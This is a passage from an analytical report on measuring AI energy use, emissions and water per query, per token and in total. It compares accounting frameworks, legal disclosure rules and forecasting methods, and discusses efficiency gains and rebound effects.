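The person calculating the score chooses the functional unit. SCI for AI narrows the choice by recommending units such as grams per token for language models and grams per workflow for agents, but many products fit both categories. In one of the Green Software Foundation's examples, the unit is a request that triggers three calls to a language model, one to plan, one to collect information and one to write. A company could report that product's score per token, per request or per workflow.

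The extension also specifies two scores. The consumer score covers running the model and the systems around it, while the provider score covers development and training. Providers can divide the second score by the number of arithmetic operations, training tokens or parameters, and each of these can give a larger model a better score even when its training caused more emissions. For example, if training a 100-billion-parameter model causes 1,000 tonnes of CO2e and training a 200-billion-parameter model causes 1,600, the larger model scores 20% better per parameter despite causing 60% more emissions.

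Readers can't add the two scores, because one is per token served and the other is, for example, per parameter. To combine them, readers would need to know how many tokens the model will serve in its lifetime, which providers keep secret.

Fixing the unit at a million tokens helps less than it appears to, because tokens of different types use very different amounts of energy. Llopis-Garcia adjusts for this by converting them all to "effective tokens":

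*effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × fresh input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339*

The divisor is there because the underlying benchmark measures energy per output token, and that energy already includes reading the benchmark's prompts. A chat request with 100 input and 500 output tokens comes to 396 effective tokens, or 66% of the 600 billed. An agent's call with 1,000 fresh input tokens, 10,000 cached ones and 500 output tokens comes to 971, or 8% of the 11,500 billed. Reported energy per million billed tokens would therefore be almost eight times as high for the chat as for the agent, even with the same model on the same machines. A figure per million tokens means little unless the provider also publishes the mix of fresh input, cached input and output tokens.

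AFNOR avoids the problem by assessing a whole year of service:

*total = a × x + b + c × y*

Here *a* is the burden of one request, *x* the number of requests in the year, *b* the training and other fixed burdens, *c* the burden of retraining the model once and *y* the number of retrainings. Suppose each request has a burden of 0.1 grams and the service answers a billion requests, which adds up to 100 tonnes. Training adds 60 tonnes and four retrainings add 10 tonnes each. The total is 200 tonnes, or 0.2 grams per request. If a provider published all five terms, readers could calculate the average with training (0.2 grams) or without it (0.1 grams). But AFNOR doesn't specify the length or quality of a request, and it accepts that its results can only be used to compare one system with another.

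### Where the boundaries differ

AFNOR draws the widest boundary, since it includes the user's device and the network. It assigns the device's burden according to how long the person uses the service and what share of the device the service occupies. If nobody has measured that share, the analyst sets it to 1. If a laptop uses 0.5 Wh while someone reads a Gemini answer that itself used 0.24 Wh, a share of 1 gives a total of 0.74 Wh. A share of 0.2, AFNOR's example for a smartphone, would give 0.34 Wh, and both totals follow AFNOR's rules.

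Llopis-Garcia includes anything that contributes at least 1% of a mid-sized model's inference footprint. Hardware manufacture contributes 2.8% and data-centre construction 1.3%, so both are included. Among the excluded items with a known upper limit, the largest is traffic over external networks, at most 0.43%. Any threshold between 0.43% and 1.3% would give the same result, which matters because Llopis-Garcia set the threshold after calculating these shares and could have chosen it to exclude particular items.

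The proposals treat training in four ways. AFNOR counts every run, including failed ones. Llopis-Garcia adds the final runs to the factor and puts all development on a separate line. SCI for AI gives training its own score. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends a separate line, but its worked example, a hypothetical company that spends $100,000 a year on AI, includes 1.8 tonnes for training in the headline result of 5.4 tonnes.

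The same framework probably counts the data centre's overhead twice. If three-quarters of an assumed 500 tokens are input, its default energy factors give exactly Google's figure of 0.24 Wh. That figure already includes cooling and power conversion, but the framework then multiplies the factors by PUE, which adds the overhead again. With the framework's recommended PUE of 1.10, the error would be 10%. Its worked example uses the American average of 1.45, which raises the company's estimated electricity use from about 8,400 to 12,200 kWh.

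This mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it, because the framework publishes every input. A provider that published only grams per million tokens could make the same mistake without outsiders finding out.

### Emission factors, water and outside checks

Under SCI, Google's prompt would come to about 0.09 grams instead of the published 0.03, because the method excludes certificates and power contracts. SCI still leaves a choice of carbon intensity factor. The relevant clause of the ISO text is headed "Location-based marginal carbon intensity", while the Green Software Foundation's current version accepts average, short-run marginal or long-run marginal factors. These can differ several-fold, and readers can't tell which one a report used if it states only that its figure was "calculated according to SCI". Dual reporting, which *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* takes from the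 current GHG Protocol guidance, solves most of this problem with little extra work.

On water, AFNOR asks for each month's on-site use, the water that power plants consume and, where possible, the source of the water the data centre withdraws. It estimates off-site water by multiplying the electricity generated off-site by a national average for water use, so it misses differences between river basins. Llopis-Garcia adds weights for local scarcity. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* asks only for on-site WUE, at the lowest priority, on the grounds that regional data for off-site water are too poor. A report should still include off-site water, with a wide range, because it is often the larger part of the total.

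None of the four requires an independent check. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) notes that companies report their own SCI scores, which could lead to inconsistent or misleading claims. AFNOR does require a company that publishes results to say whether a third party has reviewed them. Its *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), an English summary, also lists the method, the database, the location of the computing, the date and the quality of the data as items to disclose.

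### What the law requires

Among current laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an energy figure for a particular model. Providers of general-purpose models must document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". This requirement took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Green Software Foundation puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

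It is unclear whether the duty covers inference. Llopis-Garcia reads it as mainly about training, because it appears among details of the model's development, but concedes that this isn't explicit in the text. The form in the Act's code of practice has fields for training energy and, "where applicable", inference energy. Providers can claim an exemption if they lack critical information from their computing supplier. The documents go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, so customers and researchers don't see them. Amendments in July 2026 didn't change these provisions.

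Even with a published total for energy use, readers couldn't calculate energy per query without the number of queries. The European Commission must report by August 2028 on standards for energy use over an AI system's whole life, and the Green Software Foundation notes that the report may propose binding measures.

Other laws apply to buildings or companies. EU regulation 2024/1364 requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing capacity to report each site's energy and water use every year, as the first phase of a common rating scheme. Large EU companies must report emissions from their suppliers where these are significant. According to Llopis-Garcia, the revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards call for them to list purchased cloud and data-centre services separately, where applicable, from the 2027 financial year. These standards apply to companies with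 more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024 would have created a voluntary reporting system, but Congress did not pass it. California's SB 253, from 2023, covers emissions from companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in revenue, as well as emissions from their suppliers.

| Law | Figure it yields | Per query? |
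|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | energy per model, for authorities only | no |
| EU data-centre regulation | energy and water per site | no |
| Revised European reporting standards | emissions per company, with cloud services listed separately | no |
| California's SB 253 | emissions per company | no |

The company-level rules may still lead to per-token figures indirectly. A bank that has to report its cloud emissions will ask its AI supplier for a number, and may choose a supplier that has one. But Llopis-Garcia found that as of October 2026, none of the emissions tools that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer cloud customers broke down AI use by model.

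### A minimum disclosure

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests fifteen fields for providers to publish and marks four as essential: the model family, the energy per 1,000 tokens, the emissions per million tokens and the region. These would be enough for a company's emissions accounting, but not to explain why two providers' figures differ. The list has no field for the distribution of requests, cached tokens, utilisation, off-site water or uncertainty.

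The ten items below cover what the earlier comparisons lacked. The second column lists what Google published in 2025, and the third lists what is missing.

| Item | Google's 2025 disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of tasks and tokens | text prompts in the Gemini apps | token counts and mix of models |
| Mean and median | 0.24 Wh, a median based on each model's average | the mean, and the true median prompt |
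| Boundary, by component | accelerators 0.14 Wh, host 0.06, idle 0.02, overhead 0.02; mostly hardware manufacture 0.010 g | training and networks |
| Utilisation | idle machines use 10% of the energy | batch sizes |
| Allocation rule | idle energy equally among a model's prompts; hardware by machine time | none |
| Emission factors | 94 g per kWh market-based, 345 g location-based | a total using the location-based factor |
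| Water | 0.26 mL on site | off-site water, and the basins involved |
| Data period | energy from May 2025, emission factors from 2024 | none |
| Uncertainty | none | a range for each result |
| Auditor | none named | an independent check of the per-prompt figures |

Google discloses the boundary, the allocation rule and the data period well, and these are the parts that depend on careful metering. Most of the gaps concern the prompts, and Google could fill several of them from data it already has. For example, it meters the total energy and counts the prompts, so it could report the mean energy per prompt by dividing the first by the second.

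The first row would be the most useful to outsiders. A provider could publish the 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, separately for chat, reasoning and agents. It could also publish the share of energy used by the heaviest 1% of requests. Readers could then tell whether Google's median prompt is a 100-token answer or a 1,000-token one, which would settle much of the comparison with de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT.

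Mistral AI's disclosure has almost the opposite gaps. It specifies a 400-token answer, uses location-based factors and names its reviewers, but it gives no energy figure and doesn't break down its per-answer result.

Bahi's TokWatt flags would be a convenient format for the boundary row. Providers should also report energy in watt-hours before converting it to anything else, so that readers can apply any emission or water factor. The Green Software Foundation favours carbon scores but concedes that energy is easier to measure and verify.

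### Trade secrets

Providers have commercial reasons to keep some of these numbers private. Batch sizes and utilisation reveal how cheaply a company can serve a model, and lifetime tokens reveal how many customers it has. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes publishing ratios instead. For training, the provider would publish only the emissions per million tokens, so competitors would learn neither the total emissions nor the model's lifetime tokens. Outsiders couldn't check the ratio either, so they would have to rely on an auditor who has seen both numbers. For utilisation or batch size, a range such as "32 to 128 requests" would reveal less than an exact value and still rule out the low-batch assumptions behind the highest estimates.

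Meta already publishes more than this, giving processor-hours and training emissions for each release of its Llama models. Because anyone can download those models, Meta may have less to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Meta's numbers also show why outside checks matter. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports 7.0 million GPU-hours and 11,390 tonnes of CO2e for Llama 3.3. At 700 watts per GPU, that is 4.9 million kWh and 2,300 grams of CO2e per kWh, more than twice what a coal plant emits. The two numbers can't describe the same training run, so the tonnage probably covers several models. The framework still bases its training default on that tonnage. An auditor or a clear label on Meta's total would have prevented this error.

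The framework's other argument is that disclosure is in providers' own interest, because outside estimates tend to be too high. That holds for efficient providers. The framework's default values create a more general incentive, since they assign an unknown provider about three times as much electricity per token as a large cloud company, and five times the training emissions. A small, efficient provider would therefore gain a lot by publishing its own figures. But a large cloud company gets the lower default without disclosing anything, and benefits from staying silent if its true figure is higher. Raising the defaults for every provider that doesn't disclose would fix this, but would make customers' inventories less accurate until providers published their figures.

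### Cost

For many customers, detailed accounting isn't worth the trouble. Llopis-Garcia estimates that a 200-person firm's AI use causes 8.5 kg of CO2e a year, about 40 grams per person. Fifty developers using coding agents cause 2.1 tonnes on a mid-sized model, roughly a thousand times as much per person, and 8.3 tonnes on one of the largest. The first firm could reasonably report its emissions as "negligible", but the second should count its tokens.

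Both proposals for corporate accounts allow for this by accepting different grades of data. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* has three tiers, based on spending, token counts or the provider's own figures. Llopis-Garcia splits the middle tier in two, with one method for exact token counts and another for products that report only messages or users. The second method matters because many office assistants show credits instead of token counts. The top tier is empty in practice, since no major provider offers customers an independently checked figure for their own use.

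Providers would bear most of the cost of better data, but one measurement can serve all of a provider's customers. Amazon already pays an outside firm, Apex, to verify the emissions data it gives cloud customers, so an audit of per-token energy would extend existing work. Smaller developers would find reporting harder. The Green Software Foundation acknowledges that SCI for AI takes meaningful investment and that hardware manufacturers rarely publish the data it needs. Four organisations have been testing the method in a Green Software Foundation training programme, and their experience should show more clearly how much effort it takes.

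### Gaming the unit

A company that can choose its unit of measurement will tend to choose the one that makes its product look best. Suppose agent A uses 2 million tokens and causes 100 grams of emissions to fix a software bug, while agent B uses 1 million tokens and causes 80 grams. Agent A has lower emissions per million tokens (50 grams against 80), even though it causes more emissions to fix the bug. Its developer could lower the per-token figure further by making the agent reread more cached text, which adds many tokens but uses little energy.

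Standard workloads would prevent this, because every provider would report figures for the same few jobs, such as a 300-token answer, a question about a long document, a reasoning problem and a bug fix that must pass a test. The Sustainable AI Group, whose work Llopis-Garcia reviews, already publishes outside estimates of emissions per session for six reference workloads. A provider could run the same workloads and publish measurements.

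The jobs would have to run on the ordinary service, alongside customers' traffic. A test on dedicated machines could have the same weakness as AI Energy Score, which doesn't batch requests. Providers might still tune their models to the test, as they do with other benchmarks. Changing the jobs each year would limit that, and publishing the results beside the fleet-wide mean would show whether a provider did much better on the test than in normal service.

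### False precision

Detailed reporting can make weak numbers look reliable. For the same hypothetical company, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* calculates 9.1 tonnes from a simple token count, 5.4 from a detailed one and 4.5 from Google's published figure, all with location-based factors. The last two results are close, but they aren't independent checks on each other because both start from Google's 0.24 Wh.

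A published range helps only if it includes the large uncertainties. Llopis-Garcia's factor for a mid-sized model is 0.039 kg of CO2e per million tokens, and uncertainty in the inputs changes it by −18% to +29%. Serving the same model less efficiently would multiply it by 2.8. A company that published only the −18% to +29% range would leave out most of the uncertainty. Llopis-Garcia reports the two effects separately and says that nobody has tested the method's accuracy against metered energy.

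Providers know how they serve their models, so they could report the meter's error, the variation between days and sites, and the effect of each disputed accounting choice as separate numbers. Google published 0.24 Wh without a range across its data centres, which would have shown that location matters. Readers have to infer this from the 0.10 Wh that Google calculated, for another purpose, at its most efficient sites.

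## Using per-query figures in policy and forecasts

Policymakers and forecasters mostly need totals, such as the electricity that data centres will use in 2030 or the power that one site will draw at its busiest. To build a total from per-query figures, an analyst has to add up every kind of task:

*total energy = sum over all kinds of task of (number of tasks × mean energy per task)*

The formula needs the mean because a total based on the median would leave out most of the energy used by the few heaviest requests.

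The simulation by Oviedo and colleagues gives an idea of the size of this error. Their median for a standard query to a large model is 0.31 Wh, so a billion queries a day would seem to need 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 310,000 kWh. Their total is 0.73 GWh. The ratio between the two has two parts:

*0.73 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 1.8 (mean instead of median) × 1.31 (networks, spare machines and uneven demand)*

They also simulated a day on which a tenth of the billion queries are long, with a median output of 5,000 tokens. They repeated both simulations with software and hardware that are 1.5 to 3 times as efficient.

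| A billion queries a day | Current efficiency | Improved efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All standard | 0.73 GWh (30 MW on average) | 0.33 GWh (14 MW) |
| One in ten long | 1.7 GWh (71 MW) | 0.8 GWh (33 MW) |

The long queries account for about 60% of the 1.7 GWh. Efficiency gains offset almost all of that energy, but only if volume stays at a billion queries a day. ChatGPT alone was handling 2.5 billion a day by July 2025, and at that volume the 0.8 GWh would rise to 2 GWh.

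Oviedo and colleagues call AI inference a "large but manageable load" because even 10 billion queries a day, about as many as web search handles, would use around 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh) a year. That figure comes from the most favourable cell of the table. The least favourable cell gives 6.2 TWh, about five times as much, though still small compared with the electricity used by the world's data centres.

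### From one person's day to gigawatts

Bahi offers a shortcut for scaling personal use up to a population. A person who uses 24 Wh a day draws one watt on average, and a billion such people draw a gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. For a billion people, therefore:

*average power in gigawatts = watt-hours per person per day ÷ 24*

A billion short chat answers a day, at 0.34 Wh each, draw about 14 megawatts. This is half the 30 megawatts implied by the simulation above, because 0.34 Wh is the median of several estimates and leaves out idle machines. Heavier use gives much larger totals:

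| Daily use per person | Energy per person | Power for a billion people | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 chats | 1.7 Wh | 0.07 GW | 0.6 TWh |
| 20 chats, 3 reasoning answers | 21 Wh | 0.9 GW | 7.7 TWh |
| 20 chats, 20 images, 2 short videos | 279 Wh | 12 GW | 100 TWh |
| 20 chats, 10 agent tasks | 1,510 Wh | 63 GW | 550 TWh |

The 63 GW in the bottom row is nearly as much power as all the world's data centres are likely to use in 2026. Chats contribute only 0.3 GW of it. The rest depends on the figure of 150 Wh per agent task, which comes from one developer's logs. Bahi's range for the row is 25 to 122 GW.

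The number of people matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the number of software engineers worldwide at about 30 million. If each delegated ten tasks a day, the agents would draw 1.9 GW. Reaching 63 GW would take a billion people using agents as heavily as programmers do. Bahi presents the profiles as illustrations of scale, not forecasts.

### Totals from servers, surveys and meters

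Analysts can also estimate total electricity use without counting queries. They can multiply the number of servers sold by the power each one draws, survey data-centre operators, or read electricity meters. A meter at the building's grid connection gives the most reliable total, but it can't separate the electricity used for AI from that used for email or video streaming.

The most widely cited global totals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which models them from server shipments. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) puts data-centre use at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. Figures from the research firm Gartner, collected by Bahi, are lower for 2025 and higher for 2030. For data centres dedicated to AI, Ritchie gives the IEA's 2025 estimate in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, and Llopis-Garcia gives the IEA's 2030 projection.

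| | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, all data centres | 485 TWh | | 950 TWh |
| Gartner, all data centres | 447 TWh | 565 TWh | over 1,200 TWh |
| IEA, AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh | | about 465 TWh |
| Gartner, AI-optimised servers | | 175 TWh | |

The gap between the two totals widens from 9% in 2025 to at least 26% in 2030, because the IEA's figures imply growth of 14% a year and Gartner's about 22%. According to Ritchie, all four of the IEA's scenarios for 2030 fall within about 100 TWh of its central one. The IEA keeps them close together because data centres take years to build, so companies have already committed to much of the 2030 capacity. That is a good reason for a narrow range, but Gartner's forecast lies well outside it, so the range understates how much forecasters disagree.

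National projections vary too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and could use from 325 to 580 TWh in 2028.

Chip sales provide a partial check on the AI share. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported an estimate that the AI chips sold so far need over 10 GW. Running at that power all year, they would use about 88 TWh. If the 10 GW covers only the chips, multiplying by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full energy figure to its accelerator energy, gives about 150 TWh. This is close to the IEA's 155 TWh. The match is partly luck, because companies installed many of those chips during 2025 and chips rarely draw their full rated power.

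### What else uses the electricity

Chat accounts for very little of these totals. Ritchie describes a calculation from the IEA's report for 10 billion chatbot queries a day worldwide, at a generous 1 Wh each. These would use 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of the 155 TWh. The gap between the IEA's and Gartner's totals for 2025 is 38 TWh, ten times as large. A total for all data centres therefore can't be used to check a figure for one chat answer, because each answer could use three times as much energy without noticeably changing the total.

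Developing models probably takes the largest share of the remaining 98%. A single final training run uses comparatively little (Grok 4, a large model from 2025, reportedly took 0.31 TWh), but Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models. Llopis-Garcia found ratios of development to serving energy from 0.67 to 2.5, which would put development at 40% to 71% of the electricity. Those ratios come from Google and OpenAI, so they are weak evidence for AI data centres as a whole.

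The table gives rough estimates for the uses that can be quantified at all. The estimate for agents assumes that the 47% of software engineers who reported using AI daily in a 2025 survey all used coding agents as much as Couch or Hausfather did. The figure of 100 million videos a day is hypothetical because no company publishes the actual number.

| Use | Assumption | Energy per year | Share of 155 TWh |
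|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh | 4 TWh | 2% |
| Model development | 0.67 to 2.5 times serving energy | 62–111 TWh | 40–71% |
| Coding agents | 14 million developers at 1.3 to 3 kWh a day | 7–15 TWh | 4–10% |
| Video | 100 million clips a day at 124 Wh | 5 TWh | 3% |

These four uses would make up about half to nearly nine-tenths of the total. The agent row is probably too high for 2025, because Couch and Hausfather are enthusiasts and many of the developers in the survey only used a chatbot.

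Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation for the missing electricity is AI embedded in other services, which an estimate for one chatbot query leaves out. Search engines write AI summaries that users did not request, and social networks use AI to rank posts, moderate content and choose advertisements. Companies also run AI in office software, drug discovery and weather forecasting.

Idle capacity also uses electricity. It accounts for a tenth of Google's energy per prompt, but the share could be much higher at a new data centre that doesn't yet have enough customers to keep its machines busy.

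### How forecasters link chips to demand

Forecasters of computing capacity start from the number of chips and work towards the number of tokens those chips can produce. Epoch AI did this for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025:

1. Count the machines. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 of GB300s, with 72 chips in each.
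2. Choose a model and a typical request. Epoch AI used the open model Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.
3. Calculate the ideal speed. For each stage of the work, the chips need time for arithmetic and time to move data from memory, and the slower of the two sets the pace. A GB200 rack could ideally produce about 640,000 output tokens per second.
4. Correct for real conditions. In 111 benchmark runs, chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory speed, which lowers the result to 400,000.
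5. Multiply by the number of racks.

The chips would produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 input tokens per request, as in long agentic work, the same chips would produce 500 million, a fortieth as many.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI extrapolated from heavy users at Apple and Meta to software engineers worldwide and got 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. It estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, based on the tokens that Google and other providers process, and that supply was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand of 4 billion tokens per second would overtake supply of 20 billion in about 18 months. For long requests, the upper estimate of demand already exceeds supply.

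Newer estimates show how quickly these inputs change. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (November 2026). Each unit of computing therefore supports about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. If supply in the example grew 4.6-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, demand would overtake it in about 25 months. Growth in chip sales has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

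None of these growth rates applies directly to electricity use, because newer chips do more work per watt. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA. A forecaster who assumed that electricity use grows as fast as computing capacity would greatly overestimate it.

### Where an error in energy per token ends up

The effect of an error in energy per token depends on where the forecast starts. If it starts from chips and their power, the error changes the estimate of how much work the chips can do, but not the gigawatts. In the example above, if each token took twice as much energy as assumed, the same power would produce half as many tokens, and demand would overtake supply in about 10 months instead of 18.

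When a forecast multiplies token demand by energy per token, any error in the per-token figure changes the electricity estimate by the same proportion. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Hausfather's logs, in which 96% of tokens were cache reads, imply about 60 Wh per million tokens. At that rate, processing the world's tokens would draw 1.1 GW and use about 10 TWh a year. With no cache reads and eight input tokens for each output token, the factors in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* give 390 Wh per million, which would raise the totals to 7.1 GW and 63 TWh a year.

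Both results are well above the 4 TWh for chat, which supports the idea that other kinds of inference use much more electricity than people's questions to chatbots. But choosing between 10 and 63 TWh requires knowing how many of the tokens providers read from a cache. The traffic figure is also from 2026, when volumes were much higher than the average for 2025, so neither result is directly comparable with the 155 TWh.

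A mistake in the rate of improvement is worse, because it compounds. If one forecaster expects energy per token to halve every year and another expects it to fall to a third, their forecasts will differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 5 after four. It is hard to tell from past data which rate is right. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, and Google reported a 33-fold fall for its median prompt, but Yang and Armour found no clear trend across open models released over two years.

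### Efficiency and rebound

Total energy use grows when the amount of work grows faster than efficiency. It is tempting to call this a rebound effect, but economists use that term only for the extra use that the efficiency gain itself causes, usually by lowering the price:

*rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving*

Suppose a service uses 100 GWh a year and then halves its energy per answer. The expected saving is 50 GWh. If the lower price leads customers to ask for 30% more answers, the service uses 65 GWh and saves 35 GWh. That is 30% less than expected, so the rebound is 30%. If the number of answers also triples because the product has become popular, energy use reaches 195 GWh. The increase from 65 to 195 GWh isn't rebound, because the number of answers would have tripled anyway. Without the efficiency gain, the service would have used 300 GWh. When rebound exceeds 100%, an efficiency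 gain increases total energy use, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

The evidence for efficiency gains is good. In one year, the number of tokens providers processed grew about tenfold while electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by half, which suggests that energy per token fell nearly sevenfold. The comparison is rough because the periods don't quite match, the electricity figure includes training, and agents have increased the share of cached tokens, which take little energy to process.

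The evidence for rebound is much weaker. Oviedo and colleagues warn that cheaper tokens could encourage longer answers and more token-intensive work, and Epoch AI expects efficiency to create demand by making new uses affordable. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, reject the Jevons explanation for the current boom. They argue that demand is growing faster than efficiency because a new technology is spreading, not because it has become more efficient. The IEA reports that major providers tripled their active users in a year. This fits Koomey and Masanet's view, but it would also fit a large rebound, since better and cheaper models attract users.

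To measure rebound, a researcher would need to know how much more customers use a model when its price falls but its quality stays the same. This is difficult when providers release better models every few months. Free chatbots complicate it further because users pay nothing before or after an efficiency gain. Any rebound there would come from the provider, which might spend the savings on a larger model or longer reasoning.

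Optimists have some historical support. Koomey and Masanet note that data-centre electricity use roughly doubled from 2000 to 2005, which led companies to concentrate on efficiency, and that it barely grew from 2010 to 2018. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could take half of American electricity by 2010; the actual share peaked at around 2%. They also contrast a 2015 forecast that the world's data centres would use 8,000 TWh a year in 2030 with recent estimates of 600 to 800 TWh. But the IEA's latest projection, 950 TWh, is above those estimates, and Gartner's is higher.

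Koomey and Masanet recommend that forecasters publish several scenarios, including some that depart sharply from conventional wisdom. They list five things that scenarios should vary: demand for AI, computing efficiency (of which energy per query is only one part), cooling and power equipment, obstacles to construction, and government policy.

### Which number a decision needs

Most decisions about AI's electricity and water need a different number from the one in a per-query estimate.

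| Decision | Number needed | What a per-query figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | peak megawatts at the site, year by year | timing, training, the site's location |
| Water permit | litres withdrawn on the peak day, from a named basin | hot days, local supply |
| Procurement | energy per completed task | failed attempts, quality |
| National forecast | total energy of all data centres, by type of work | everything except the task it describes |

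A utility has to supply a data centre at its busiest moment. In the fleet simulated by Oviedo and colleagues, demand varies between 50% and 100% of capacity over the day, and each server draws 9.2 kW on average and 11.3 kW at the peak. A planner who multiplied daily queries by energy per query would get only the average demand, so a connection sized to that figure would be about a fifth too small even if every other input were right.

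Real sites are less predictable than that. The IEA notes that operators often ask for larger connections than they initially need and then add servers gradually, so nobody knows when the peak will come or how high it will be. If the utility builds for a load that never arrives, other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment. An AI data centre's load can also swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. An operator that generates its own power from gas has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable.

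Because peak demand matters so much, a small change in when data centres use power can help the grid more than a large improvement in efficiency. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have room for another 76 GW if American data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. Saving the same 0.25% by making every query slightly more efficient would free up almost no capacity.

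Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but Ritchie reports that they use more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, so a query that is harmless on one grid can add to a shortage on another. Water permits likewise depend on how much the local supply can provide on the hottest days.

A company choosing between two AI agents can compare their energy use per completed task on a sample of its own work. For a company buying machines to run agents, the power supply may limit how many agents it can run. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while staying fast enough for users. The benchmark is a good guide to capacity but not to energy per completed task, because an agent that fails takes up as much capacity as one that succeeds.

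Forecasters can estimate national electricity demand from data on chips or metered electricity use, and need energy per query only to explain what the electricity is used for. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. Totals broken down by training, chat, agents, video and embedded uses would help forecasters more than another median figure for energy per query. To forecast the emissions of a proposed data centre, an analyst would also need long-run marginal emission factors.

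### Per-query figures in public debate

Critics of per-query figures persuasively argue that a company that publishes 0.24 Wh for a median text prompt draws attention to one of its least energy-intensive products. Readers who multiply that figure by the number of prompts will conclude that AI uses hardly any electricity, although AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025. The figure also makes AI's energy use seem like a matter of personal restraint. The calculation above suggests that about 98% of those data centres' electricity use would remain if everyone stopped asking chatbots questions.

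The opposite mistake is just as common: for years, people used inflated figures, such as 3 Wh per query or a bottle of water per email, to argue that ordinary chatbot use was wasteful. Better estimates corrected this. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use, even counting a share of the energy for developing the model, so a student need not feel guilty about asking ten questions.

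Heavy users can also use per-query figures to judge when their use has become significant. Ritchie estimates that a hundred chat questions take about 30 Wh, which is as much electricity as the US uses per person in just over a minute. Someone who runs 24 agent tasks a day, at an assumed 100 Wh each, uses 2.4 kWh, or around 7% of daily US electricity use per person. The chat user and the agent user could both say they "use AI every day", so a single figure for an AI query would mislead at least one of them.

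A per-query figure helps people judge their own AI use if they know what kind of task it describes. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to approve a data centre, because the site's peak load, water withdrawals and any gas turbines it runs will affect the neighbours. Ostrovsky reports, for example, that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 data centre after the company installed turbines there.
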